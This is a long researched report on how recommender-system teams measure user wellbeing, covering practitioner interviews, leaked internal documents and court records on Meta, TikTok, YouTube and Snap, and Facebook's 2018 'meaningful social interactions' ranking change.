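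### Returning customers as evidence

Measuring retention addresses some of these difficulties, because people who get bored or feel badly treated can leave. Practitioners at the Chinese platform reasoned this way about variety, which one engineer linked to "long-term user retention", and about fairness, which a product manager said affects whether the platform survives. They used retention to correct for short-term purchases, so they weren't simply equating clicks with satisfaction.

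The most developed version of the argument comes from a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the opening post, *Aligning recommender systems as cause area*, Vendrov (2019) argued that the metrics behind popular recommenders are "only weakly correlated with what users care about". A commenter named TedSanders, who worked on Netflix's recommender at the time, disagreed. He wrote that Netflix has a financial incentive to maximize subscriptions rather than viewing, so if people pay for what they want, "Netflix ought to be aligned with what they want", though he qualified this with "theoretically".

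This is a better argument than pointing to hours watched. People usually decide whether to keep paying when they aren't halfway through a series, so the decision is closer to what Kleinberg and colleagues call the reflective self. But a subscription covers the whole service. Someone might gladly pay for three good films a month and still regret the evenings that autoplay took up, and cancelling would mean giving up the films. Habit can also keep people subscribed. And the argument doesn't apply to a free service that sells ads, where each extra hour of viewing can earn money even if the viewer regrets it. In the same thread, TedSanders defended YouTube, which depends much more on ads.

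He was also sceptical about asking people what they want. Only a small fraction of Netflix users rate anything, and people who say they prefer uplifting documentaries may watch reality crime shows. TedSanders asked whether, if Netflix recommended the documentaries and more people cancelled, that would mean their true preference was not to have Netflix, and said it was unclear. His uncertainty is reasonable, because the cancellations would show that the change was bad for Netflix, but some of those who left might be pleased with how they now spend their evenings.

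### The demand for a measurement

TedSanders, who worked on a recommender system, had a more basic objection to Vendrov's post, which asked why such systems weren't already "aligned" with users' interests. "I genuinely don't know what this means," he wrote. He knew of no way to measure alignment, and "without a measurement, I don't know how to tell whether we're making ...".

He did propose a minimum standard, which was that people should prefer a system's recommendations to a random selection. Netflix's and YouTube's recommendations would certainly meet it, so in that basic sense the systems were already aligned. This is a very low standard, since the party guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' example might also prefer the unwanted potato chips to something picked at random from the host's kitchen.

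Someone in the thread suggested asking instead whether the user is better off because the system exists. The Facebook and Instagram deactivation trials have since tested something close to this, so the demand for a measurement isn't impossible to meet. But a trial of an entire platform is little help to an engineer deciding on one ranking change, so TedSanders had a point about everyday work.

All 11 participants in Yan and colleagues' fairness study were personally interested in fairness and explicitly required to work on it. They began each project by guessing where the data might be unfair and writing a metric to check. One participant called these early metrics "intuition-based". They then searched the model's results by hand, released the model to users and found problems they hadn't anticipated, which led them to write more metrics. A typical project ended with more than five new ones.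 About half of the participants had trouble reusing old metrics because earlier teams had documented their work badly.

Work on fairness continued without a standard measure, but it competed with goals that already had one. Every participant spent 10% or less of their time on fairness and more than half on building and checking models. Most were neutral about changing this split. One wanted more time for fairness but thought the proportion made sense, since "improving 'important' metrics brings more impact". Another worried about applying published methods to a live system: "If the model performance drops a lot, it is a disaster."

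Engineers were much happier to take instructions from lawyers than from fairness teams. Legal teams joined projects early and told them which data they couldn't use. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no'," one participant said. Fairness teams usually arrived after the model was already running, and most participants could choose whether to act on their advice. They would typically remove one input if asked, but a request that needed a lot of work meant "another broader discussion". The lawyers' rules constrained the model without any fairness score, and a company could treat wellbeing in a similar way, for example by forbidding autoplay late at night for children, even if it never found a good wellbeing metric. Somebody would still have to decide that the rule was worth the lost engagement.

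### What shapes these views

Interviewees' answers seem to depend somewhat on their jobs. When Chen and colleagues asked about fairness, algorithm engineers concentrated on things they could count, such as how often the system displays less popular items. Product managers talked more about balancing users, merchants and other considerations. This is weak evidence, since the study interviewed only six engineers and two product managers. Opinions about metrics also didn't divide clearly by role. A product manager said that "accuracy can be reflected in metrics", while an engineer warned that chasing accuracy would bore people.

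Distance from users may matter more. Landesman and colleagues' participants often watched children try out a product, which made click counts look inadequate. Workers at the companies Lenhart studied often designed for people like themselves, who love technology and have good internet connections, and were disappointed when other people didn't like the result. Lenhart and Owens waited to see whether workers would mention teenagers, but in almost every interview they had to raise the subject themselves. Workers then said they mostly thought about adults. At large companies, a few people had the job of thinking about young people, and everyone else could leave it to them.

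Companies also affect what staff know by choosing what data to collect. Some workers told Lenhart they couldn't say whether children used their platform because it didn't record users' ages. The companies gave privacy as the reason, and checking ages does require more personal data. But Lenhart thought not knowing also spared a company any legal or moral duty to build something better for those users. Lenhart and Owens call this "strategic ignorance". An engineer at such a company could sincerely report seeing no evidence of harm to children.

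In Landesman and colleagues' interviews, company culture affected how staff approached children's wellbeing. Where management had made it an explicit goal and paid for expert advice, even newcomers without training in child development felt able to design for it. At a company where nobody used the term day to day, one participant began to wonder during the interview, "why don't we put this at the forefront of what we talk about more?" Another company had hired so many advisers that its staff were "careful to the point of exhaustion", and the work slowed down.

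None of the five studies compares what junior and senior staff think of their metrics, but some of Widder and colleagues' participants found that seniority affects what people can do about a concern.

### Raising a concern

Broader surveys find that many software developers are uneasy about their work but vary in how confident they are about acting on that unease. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey in which over half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 61% of 123 practitioners who saw ethical issues in their software felt that their opinions on those issues counted, while a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. Neither survey is specifically about feeds, so the regrets could concern other problems, such as surveillance or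 faulty code.

At the companies Lenhart studied, staff responsible for young people often saw a product only when it was nearly finished. They warned that it would hurt children, but the company launched it anyway and later had to patch the problems. Legal and safety staff had learned to avoid looking like "blockers", so they worked out what motivated a product manager and offered several options instead of refusing.

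Software engineers elsewhere used similar tactics. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees was worried about a project to identify people from photographs. He persuaded managers to switch to checking whether two photographs show the same person, partly by pointing out that the team didn't have the staff for the harder task. Another interviewee said that successes like this come down to "a marketing concern, to be honest". The tactic works when the ethical choice is cheaper or better for the company's image. An engineer who wants to lower the weight on comments could argue that angry threads drive people away in the long run, but would need retention data to support this.

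Bad publicity gives staff another argument. One worker told Lenhart and Owens that "historically the best lever for change has been negative press". A prominent article about one person's terrible experience could set the priorities for an entire product. Workers also brought up other companies' disasters, because product managers don't want to launch a product that ends the same way. Reports by outside groups helped most when they named specific changes for the platform to make.

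Outside pressure probably works better for some harms than for others. Workers said suicides, school shootings and sex trafficking had made companies think about safety. A slight worsening of mood across millions of users, or an extra 48 minutes a day that people would rather have back, doesn't give a reporter one person's story to tell. Staff worried about ordinary overuse therefore have less outside help.

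A company's response also depends on how much it is being asked to change. Widder and colleagues sort concerns by whether they involve a bug, a feature, a whole product or the organization's reason for existing. Companies were sometimes glad to hear about bugs. Features were harder to change, even when the engineer had a solution. One engineer's boss wanted an app to track workers' locations, and the engineer suggested switching the tracking off whenever workers left the site. The boss shared the privacy concern but said the fix was too much work.

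Only two of the 115 survey respondents mentioned addictive products, so Widder and colleagues say little directly about feeds, but their categories are still useful here. Changing one weight in a value model is like changing a feature, while asking a company funded by advertising to stop aiming for engagement comes much closer to questioning its reason for existing. An engineer at a payday lender felt that the only honest way to object was to tell the founders to close the business, and concluded, "It's not really a concern you can raise."

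### Refusing and leaving

Engineers who can't get a decision changed sometimes work around it. One survey respondent, told to build a system for getting past spam filters, deliberately built a poor one. Others asked to move to a different project, though the original project usually continues without them. Moving is easier for senior people at companies with plenty of other work.

Some engineers refused openly. One who worked on hospital software thought a rushed update would put patients at risk, so he refused to do it and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. Another engineer objected that rounding off map coordinates would wrongly deny people flood insurance. The client said she didn't care, the engineer's manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

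How much people risk by speaking up depends on their circumstances. Interviewees mentioned children, medical conditions and the cost of living as reasons to stay quiet. An engineer on a temporary US work visa who loses a job may have to find another quickly or leave the country. Savings made it easier to act, and one interviewee had money from a father's life insurance. Speaking up left some interviewees with anxiety or depression. A director told one interviewee that his career in the aid sector was "pretty much over".

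It is also hard to predict whether leaving will change anything. After one contractor resigned, he heard that the client had cancelled the project. Another engineer turned down a contract on ethical grounds, and the company hired someone else. The engineer who declined came to think that he would have done better to take the job and do it badly.

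## What do leaks, testimony and court records show that teams knew?

Since 2021, whistleblowers, journalists and courts have made public many internal documents from Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snap, the company that owns Snapchat. These documents can be more candid than interviews with researchers, because people rarely expect outsiders to read what they write to colleagues. The documents show that some employees measured how many users had lost control of their use, called it addiction and told senior executives. Most of the documents came out because somebody was building a case against the companies, so they reveal much less about other employees.

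### How the records became public

Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, copied internal research and staff discussions before leaving the company in 2021. She gave them to Congress, US financial regulators and the press. In a television interview that October, she linked engagement-based ranking to advertising revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Haugen's 2021 Facebook Claims Put Engagement Incentives Under Scrutiny*. Facebook replied that over 35,000 people in more than 40 teams had worked on safety for the 2020 US election.

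In the leaked files, employees openly argue about whether ranking was good for users. Gizmodo lists a May 2018 presentation in which an employee asked "Is Ranking Good?", and Gizmodo sums up the answer in another document as "sometimes, for some people". In August 2019 an employee saw "compelling evidence" that optimizing for engagement was partly why hate speech and misinformation flourished on the platform.

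Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 to work on wellbeing at Instagram. He testified to a Senate subcommittee in November 2023. Hendrix (2023) writes in *Transcript Senate Hearing on Social Media and Teen Mental Health* that Béjar discussed evidence he had taken to Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer. According to The Washington Times (2023), he told senators that his former bosses knew of things they could do and "chose not to do them".

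In August 2026, Béjar was the first witness when a group of states took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. He testified that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety measures (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). Meta denies the states' allegations.

The TikTok documents came out by accident. In October 2024 Kentucky sued the company and blacked out parts of its complaint, but public radio reporters found they could read the hidden passages by copying and pasting the text. TikTok objected that the complaint used misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context.

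The largest release began on 21 November 2025, when lawyers for six school districts filed the *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). The 235-page brief quotes internal documents from all four companies. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* noted that weekend that the documents themselves were not yet public. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". TikTok, Google and Snapchat did not immediately comment. In 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, rejected many of the requests to keep evidence secret and quoted some of that evidence in two orders.

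### What the judge's orders can establish

Both orders answer motions for summary judgment, in which one side asks the judge to decide the case without a trial because the facts aren't in real dispute. Gonzalez Rogers issued them in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from February, let a Kentucky school district's case against the four companies continue. *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from June, did the same for the states' case against Meta.

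At this stage a judge has to interpret the evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial. When Gonzalez Rogers writes that "evidence exists" of something, she means that a jury could reasonably believe it. She hasn't decided that it is true.

Gonzalez Rogers's orders are still more reliable than the districts' brief, because she had heard the companies' arguments and she claims less. The districts' lawyers write that what Meta knew "should shock the conscience", while she writes only that "at least some employees believed the platforms cultivated compulsive use to maximize engagement".

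Internal documents can prove that particular people at a company recognised a problem by a particular date, but not whether those people were 2% of the staff or 60%. Lawyers search a company's files for the most damaging passages, and an employee who is content with watch time as a metric has no reason to write an alarmed message about it.

Short quotations can also mislead. The June order includes an employee's remark that "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology", which on its own reads like a confession. The plaintiffs' brief quotes more of the passage, which comes from a work plan by a senior Instagram researcher. The researcher was arguing that a company committed to people's wellbeing should warn them about these effects and give them more control. The date of the work plan is unclear because the brief puts the same exhibit in 2017 on one page and around the end of 2019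 on another.

### Instagram's research on teenagers

The best-known documents in Haugen's leak are Instagram's 2019 studies of teenagers. One surveyed 2,503 users aged 13 to 17, and one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. In May and again in October of that year, the company also surveyed 30,000 Instagram users of all ages about bad experiences on the app. Teenagers reported significantly more bad experiences than adults in 11 of the 18 problem areas.

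Other figures from this research are easy to misread because they describe only teenagers who already had a problem. Among those who had felt unattractive, 41% said the feeling started on Instagram. Among those who had wanted to kill themselves, 6% said the desire started there. In another study, 32% of teenage girls said that Instagram made things worse when they were already unhappy with their bodies. An internal slide summarized a similar result as "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls", omitting that it applied only to girls who already had such issues. If, hypothetically, 40% of girls had them, one in three of that group would be about 13% of all girls.

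Facebook made this objection in September 2021. It added that on 11 of 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. It also released the slides with annotations that stressed the limits of the research.

The researchers were unhappy with the annotations. The researcher who wrote the 30,000-person surveys complained that the company was "absolutely throwing us under the bus". Another employee understood why the company had to "defend against the causal claim externally" but asked why it was so hard, internally, to take responsibility for users' bad experiences. This employee seems to have believed that the survey answers justified doing more, even if they couldn't prove that Instagram caused a teenager's unhappiness. That is reasonable, because a company doesn't need proof of causation to act on a complaint from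 one teenager in five.

### Béjar's survey and the count of rule-breaking posts

Béjar's main complaint was that Meta measured the wrong thing. At Instagram he helped run a recurring survey called Bad Emotional Experience Feedback, or BEEF, which asked about 238,000 users about their experiences in the previous week. According to The Record, 13% of users under 16 had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram that week.

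Meta's usual measure was prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. In Oakland, Béjar read jurors an email he had sent to Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, about the gap between the prevalence Meta reported and the harm users reported. Gulf Times' *Former Meta engineer resumes testimony in landmark trial over social media's harm* (2026) quotes Béjar as saying that young people "were experiencing harm at extraordinarily high rates".

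Both measures can be accurate. If one view in 2,000 goes to a rule-breaking post, the prevalence is 0.05%. If such posts turn up at random, 63% of teenagers who look at 2,000 posts a week will see at least one each week. A parent would probably rather know this second figure than the prevalence, which a company could truthfully report.

The two measures also cover different events. A stranger's sexual message to a 14-year-old isn't a view of a post, and its wording may not break any rule. Prevalence is useful for judging how well moderators enforce the rules, but it leaves out harm that the rules don't cover.

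The survey has weaknesses too. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as an unwanted advance, and people who have had a bad week may be more willing to answer. But even if the true figure were half of 13%, more than one in sixteen young users would still receive unwanted advances each week.

Meta argued that Béjar's opinions went beyond the scope of his work at the company. It also asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude his testimony because he had deleted Signal messages to other former employees, but she refused. The missing messages justify some caution about his account, but the survey and the email to Cox don't depend on his memory.

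### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Facebook began planning an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to find out how its apps affect people. Researchers would ask randomly chosen users to stay off Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with users who carried on as normal. Working with the survey firm Nielsen, the team planned to combine questionnaires with data from the apps and from participants' phones. Project staff thought the design was of "much higher quality" than the outside research they had read.

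In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to a September 2020 presentation quoted in the plaintiffs' brief.

Meta then stopped the project. Internally, it said that "the existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers. People who had read that Facebook was bad for them might expect to feel better without it, and say that they did. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, asked whether the company could really claim that the effect was "all due to media conditioning/perception". Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. A third worried that if the company kept bad results to itself and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco companies.

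When the brief became public, Stone told reporters that Meta had ended the study because its methodology was flawed. The flaw is real, since people who quit an app know they have quit. But it affects every deactivation study, including the large 2020 election trial that Meta employees helped write up and publish, and Facebook's researchers must also have known about it when they designed Mercury. Clegg's question matters because expectations could explain some of the improvement without explaining all of it, and Meta would have needed a better study to find out.

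The quotations in the brief also leave out how many people took part and how much better they felt. In the election trial, people who left Facebook felt only slightly better, and Mercury's effect may have been just as small. The pilot is good evidence that Facebook's staff had a worrying experimental result in 2020, but it adds little to what outside researchers have since found.

The districts' lawyers also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked in writing whether Facebook could determine if increased use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression. The company answered "No". The Mercury result in the brief is about users in general, so it doesn't contradict that answer by itself. The 2019 research, in which young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression, is closer to what the senators asked about and makes the answer look evasive at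 best.

### Surveys of lost control at Meta

Meta's researchers mostly avoided the word "addiction" in formal work and studied "problematic use" instead. When someone asked in one internal exchange whether to use the word "addiction", the reply was "we would never want to say that!" Under one definition, people had problematic use if they felt guilty about using Facebook or unable to control their use, and if it also harmed their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. Both had to happen "very often" or "all the time".

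The brief describes a series of these studies.

| Year | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,300 Facebook users, in an intern's project | The intern's model counted "nearly 200k people" as addicted |
| 2018 | 20,000 Facebook users in the US | 3.1% had severe problematic use and 55% had mild |
| 2019 | 42,000 people in several countries | 12.5% had problematic use |
| 2023 | 4,000 American teenagers | On Instagram, 37% often used it without paying attention and 28% had trouble controlling their use |
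| 2023 | 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries | On Instagram, the figures for young people were nearly 40% and 20% |

The researchers had rewritten their questions and surveyed more countries, so the rise from 3.1% to 12.5% doesn't mean the problem quadrupled in a year. Meta published the lower figure and called it an upper bound, but according to the districts' lawyers, it never published the higher one. Even the lower figure represents a lot of people, as Zuckerberg acknowledged in his deposition when he said 3% of billions is "millions of people".

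Senior managers saw at least some of this. The District Court's June order cites a 2019 email to Zuckerberg, copied to Mosseri, that contained statistics on problematic use and mentioned "increasing scientific evidence" of harm to wellbeing. The order also quotes Zuckerberg's deposition, in which a lawyer asked whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real problem for "a meaningful portion of its users", and he answered "Yes". This is stronger evidence than any chat message, because the chief executive said it under oath and the question was hard to misunderstand.

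Other staff connected the problem to their own targets. In a December 2020 discussion of self-control, a senior data scientist with a doctorate in neuroscience thought it was clear that some users were addicted, and wrote, "I worry that driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive." A session, the metric behind this worry, is one visit to the app. Kleinberg and colleagues later described much the same concern with their two-selves model.

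A 2023 Instagram presentation reported that 56% of the teenagers surveyed found it hard to manage their time on social media, and that those who said use interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. It described problematic use as a "driver of churn", meaning that it makes users leave. This partly supports the argument that a company tracking retention will notice when it treats people badly, though only once they leave.

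A team that knows about a weakness may want to use it rather than protect people from it. The June order quotes another Meta document, which notes that teenagers are sensitive to the "feel good effects of dopamine" and adds, "This presents opportunities for us." Gonzalez Rogers treated this as evidence of intent that a jury could consider.

Meta argues in its defence that "social media addiction" isn't a recognised diagnosis. Neither of the two standard manuals of mental disorders lists it. Meta also argues that some employees' beliefs don't show that the executives who spoke in public shared them. Mosseri told Congress in 2021, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive." Gonzalez Rogers replied that the main American manual dates from 2013 and that an ordinary listener wouldn't take such a statement to be about a diagnosis. She left a jury to decide whether the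 executives' statements were false.

### The "principle-less" algorithm

One Meta employee described the ranking algorithm as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally empirical, principle-less way". The employee added that the company's lawyers on youth issues might not realise this was true for teenagers too, and that claims in "the lawsuits" were therefore "somewhat hard to refute". The message comes from Exhibit 218 to the plaintiffs' brief, and the lawyers give neither the author's name nor a date. It must have been written after the first of those lawsuits, so probably in 2022 or later.

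The rest of the sentence suggests that "principle-less" is meant in a technical sense, not as an accusation of bad character. A "maximally empirical" team keeps whatever raises its metrics in an A/B test and doesn't need a theory of why a post is good for anyone. Another Meta document describes the algorithm as "a blind mathematical process with no principles". This is a harsh but fair description of a value model whose terms are all predicted clicks, comments and viewing time.

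The employee's description of Meta's feeds is incomplete, because they also use survey predictions. Meta's own expert witness on algorithms said he did not dispute that the ranking systems "employ user engagement objectives", a weaker claim than saying they maximize only engagement. Meta's public position has been further from the employee's. When a senator asked Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, in 2021 whether the business model was to have more people looking for longer, she answered that this "is not actually how we build our products".

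### Compulsive use at TikTok and YouTube

By March 2019, TikTok's staff had heard parents complain about addiction. According to the districts' lawyers, an internal report from that month called this "concerning for young minds" but also "a good thing for the platform". The lawyers quote only these two fragments and join them with their own words, so the writer may have endorsed the second view or just noted that heavy use helps growth.

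In a much clearer 2021 analysis, TikTok's Trust and Safety team, which works on protecting users, concluded that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant and our users need better tools". The team wrote that compulsive use correlates with anxiety and with loss of memory formation, analytical skills and empathy. It also found that the biggest thing putting users off TikTok was their belief that it is addictive. As at Instagram, some staff could see that the problem was also bad for the business.

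Other TikTok documents put a user's "habit moment", when use becomes automatic, at about 260 videos in the first week. At 15 seconds a video, that is 65 minutes of viewing. A senior safety executive at TikTok testified that he had deleted the app and installed blocking software to limit his own use.

In the District Court's February order, Judge Gonzalez Rogers is more restrained about TikTok. She cites evidence that the company knew minors "do not have the executive mental function to control their screen time", and that some of them used the app for more than six hours a day.

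The most quotable evidence about YouTube is a 2016 presentation to executives. As quoted in the brief, it said that the team behind the main app "aspire[d] to create an app that is…Addictive". The lawyers added the brackets and the ellipsis, and a reader can't tell what they removed. People in the industry also used words like "addictive" as praise at the time, much as the developers of music recommenders talked about "hooking" listeners. The next line of the presentation, which said the experience should "compel users to come back more and more often", is harder to interpret innocently.

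By 2018, some YouTube staff were describing the same aim as a problem. Their presentation *Double Rainbow: A Vision of Digital Wellbeing at YouTube* stated that "YouTube is designed around increasing users' engagement, not maintaining user's intention," and listed poor sleep, isolation, anxiety and depression among its possible effects. One version estimated that 10% of users aged 13 to 24 habitually watched for two hours a day, and 5% for three hours. The staff wanted to persuade colleagues to take wellbeing more seriously, so they had a reason to put the problem strongly. But they clearly understood that a system can succeed by its own metrics while leading people away from what they came to do.

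The four companies disputed the school district's case as a whole. They argued that much of its evidence was about smartphones or social media in general, and that the district blamed them for content and features that US law protects. Those arguments are about who is legally responsible for harm to schools rather than what staff believed.

### What Snap did not study

Snap's founders were using the phrase "Snapchat addiction" as early as 2013. Much of the later discussion was about Streaks, a feature that counts the days in a row that two friends have sent each other pictures and disappears if they miss a day. The product team called Streaks an "accidentally addictive, somewhat unhealthy feature that gamifies friendship in a weird way" when more than fifty million people had them. An engineering document described the feature as a "self-perpetuating, anxiety driven system".

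The brief quotes little research from Snap, because the company seems to have done very little on the subject. Its head of user research testified that nobody had ever asked her to study users' mental health, and that knowing whether they were addicted "wouldn't have anything to do with" her job. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive, said under oath that he had never commissioned research into whether Snapchat endangered young people. A former safety product manager called mental health "volunteer work" at the company. This resembles what Lenhart and Owens call strategic ignorance, although a company might also skip such research because it doesn't expect to learn anything useful.

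The allegations against Meta are more detailed than those against the other three companies, probably in part because Meta ran so many surveys. The amount of incriminating material is therefore a poor guide to which product does the most harm. Such material also gives companies a reason to stop surveying users. Meta's 2023 study of 4,000 teenagers went ahead only after a "senior leadership-level legal escalation", according to an internal document. One employee objected to the study's catchy acronym, MYST, because such a name would sound "more interesting when/if it leaks".

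## What happened when Facebook changed its ranking goal in 2018?

In January 2018 Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) changed the goal of its feed ranking, citing users' wellbeing as one reason. Internal documents later leaked by Frances Haugen describe how staff turned that goal into a formula, how the formula went wrong and which fixes executives rejected.

### Passive and active use

The scientific case rested on a distinction between passive use, such as scrolling, and active use, such as writing to friends. *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017), a post by two Facebook researchers on the company's blog, summarised the evidence. In a University of Michigan experiment, students who were randomly assigned to read Facebook for ten minutes ended the day in a worse mood than those assigned to post or chat with friends. A survey study found worse mental health among people who clicked on about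 four times as many links as average, or liked twice as many posts. In a study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness and depression.

Only the first of these three studies was an experiment, and it measured one day's mood. In the Carnegie Mellon study, the benefits were larger when people talked with close friends, and broadcasting status updates wasn't enough to produce them. These findings don't suggest that arguing with strangers under a news story improves wellbeing.

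### The announcement and the 50 million hours

On 11 January 2018, Zuckerberg wrote that product teams' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them "have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour friends and family, along with posts that inspire "back-and-forth discussion in the comments". People would see fewer videos and other posts from publishers and businesses. Mosseri added that goading people into commenting didn't count as a meaningful interaction.

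At the end of January 2018, Facebook (2018) announced that it had cut the time people spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day, about 5% of the total, or two minutes for each daily user. WGBH (2018) noted that the figure covers the last quarter of 2017, before Facebook applied the new goal to News Feed in January. The fall came from earlier changes, including one that showed people fewer viral videos.

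Facebook accepted some loss of daily use. Zuckerberg told investors that the changes had contributed to a decline in some countries, according to StatementDog's transcript of the earnings call, *Meta Platforms, Inc. (FB) 2017 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. He also made a business case for the changes, saying that people will sit through ads for something they care about but skip a viral video if an ad comes up. Make Tech Easier's *Facebook Being Used Less, But They’re Not Worried* reported that Sandberg called the effect on monetization "certainly not negative". Advertising revenue that quarter was 48% higher than a year earlier.

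Staff had another reason for the change, which Facebook publicized less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). The company feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. A data scientist later wrote that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that professionally made video was part of the problem. One employee evidently saw no conflict between keeping users and protecting their wellbeing. In a training video, the employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and then added, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

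### How "meaningful" became a number

Facebook called its new metric meaningful social interactions, or MSI. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report from October 2021, Metz writes that staff decided the metric's weights in little over a month at the end of 2017. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction.

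Staff also analysed experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments. They used the results to predict how many more original posts the recipients would write. The weights therefore reflected both what people found meaningful and what got them to write more original posts, which the company was short of.

The table lists the points at launch. Facebook multiplied them by 0.5 if the people interacting only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

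| Interaction | Points | Points between strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.3 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 | 1.5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 | 4.5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 9 |

Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for event invitations but agree on the rest. A comment was "significant" if it contained about five or more different words. Messages and reshares could also qualify if they included a photo or video. The points for reshares are odd, because many of the people surveyed put a low value on having their posts reshared. They saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

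The discount for strangers followed the research, but it was too small to offset the weight on comments, and the formula did not account for whether a comment was kind. Assuming interactions between friends counted in full, a stranger's five-word insult was worth nine points, as much as nine friends' likes and more than a friend's heart emoji. Until 2020, even a comment that just said "yes" counted as 15 likes. Two strangers who traded ten such insults each would earn 180 points, the same as twelve one-word congratulations from friends.

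Another part of the system, called downstream MSI, made reshares even more powerful. It predicted how much people would comment on and share a post as it passed along a chain of reshares, rather than how the viewer would react. A rumour could therefore rank high in someone's feed because it was likely to start an argument among people they had never met.

At least one employee had warned that the extra weight for emoji reactions could favour "controversial" posts and let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to the Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). A colleague replied, "It's possible."

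### What the change did

By the company's own measures, MSI mostly worked. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved daily user numbers. Staff also found that people considered posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy. But data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many felt that their feeds had got worse.

Sources disagree about whether people spent less time on Facebook after the change. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that lists revenue and time spent looking at News Feed among the things that rose during 2018. Both could be true if people spent less time in other parts of Facebook, but the published accounts don't settle the question.

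Publishers complained early. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of ...". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a business reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year.

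In a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a Facebook researcher reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative, and found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is a correlation, and shocking news would draw both clicks and angry comments under any ranking system, but it does show that publishers had something to gain from anger.

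Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted their posts to the new ranking. According to an internal report of April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own nastiness, and Spain was in a crisis over Catalan independence. Still, the Polish team was admitting to something unflattering, and its account is consistent with what the formula rewarded.

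Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Data scientists had made a narrower claim, that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on some kinds of public posts, including political ones and news. That could be true even if Facebook had little effect on polarization overall.

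In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity worker, whose job was to reduce harmful content, argues that Facebook's internal "posting culture" makes the leaked files easy to misread. An employee's post may be one opinion in a long argument rather than a company finding.

### The reshare proposals

Several proposed fixes targeted reshares, because researchers had found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent" among them. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Staff later focused on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that weakening it for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. It was also making changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

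Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. Her April 2020 memo about the meeting says, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". He was open to testing, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The wording is Stepanov's, but she was writing to colleagues who had to act on it. If she reported him correctly, MSI had become a guardrail metric, and Facebook would not launch a fix to the feed that reduced comments and shares too much, even though it had introduced MSI in the name of wellbeing.

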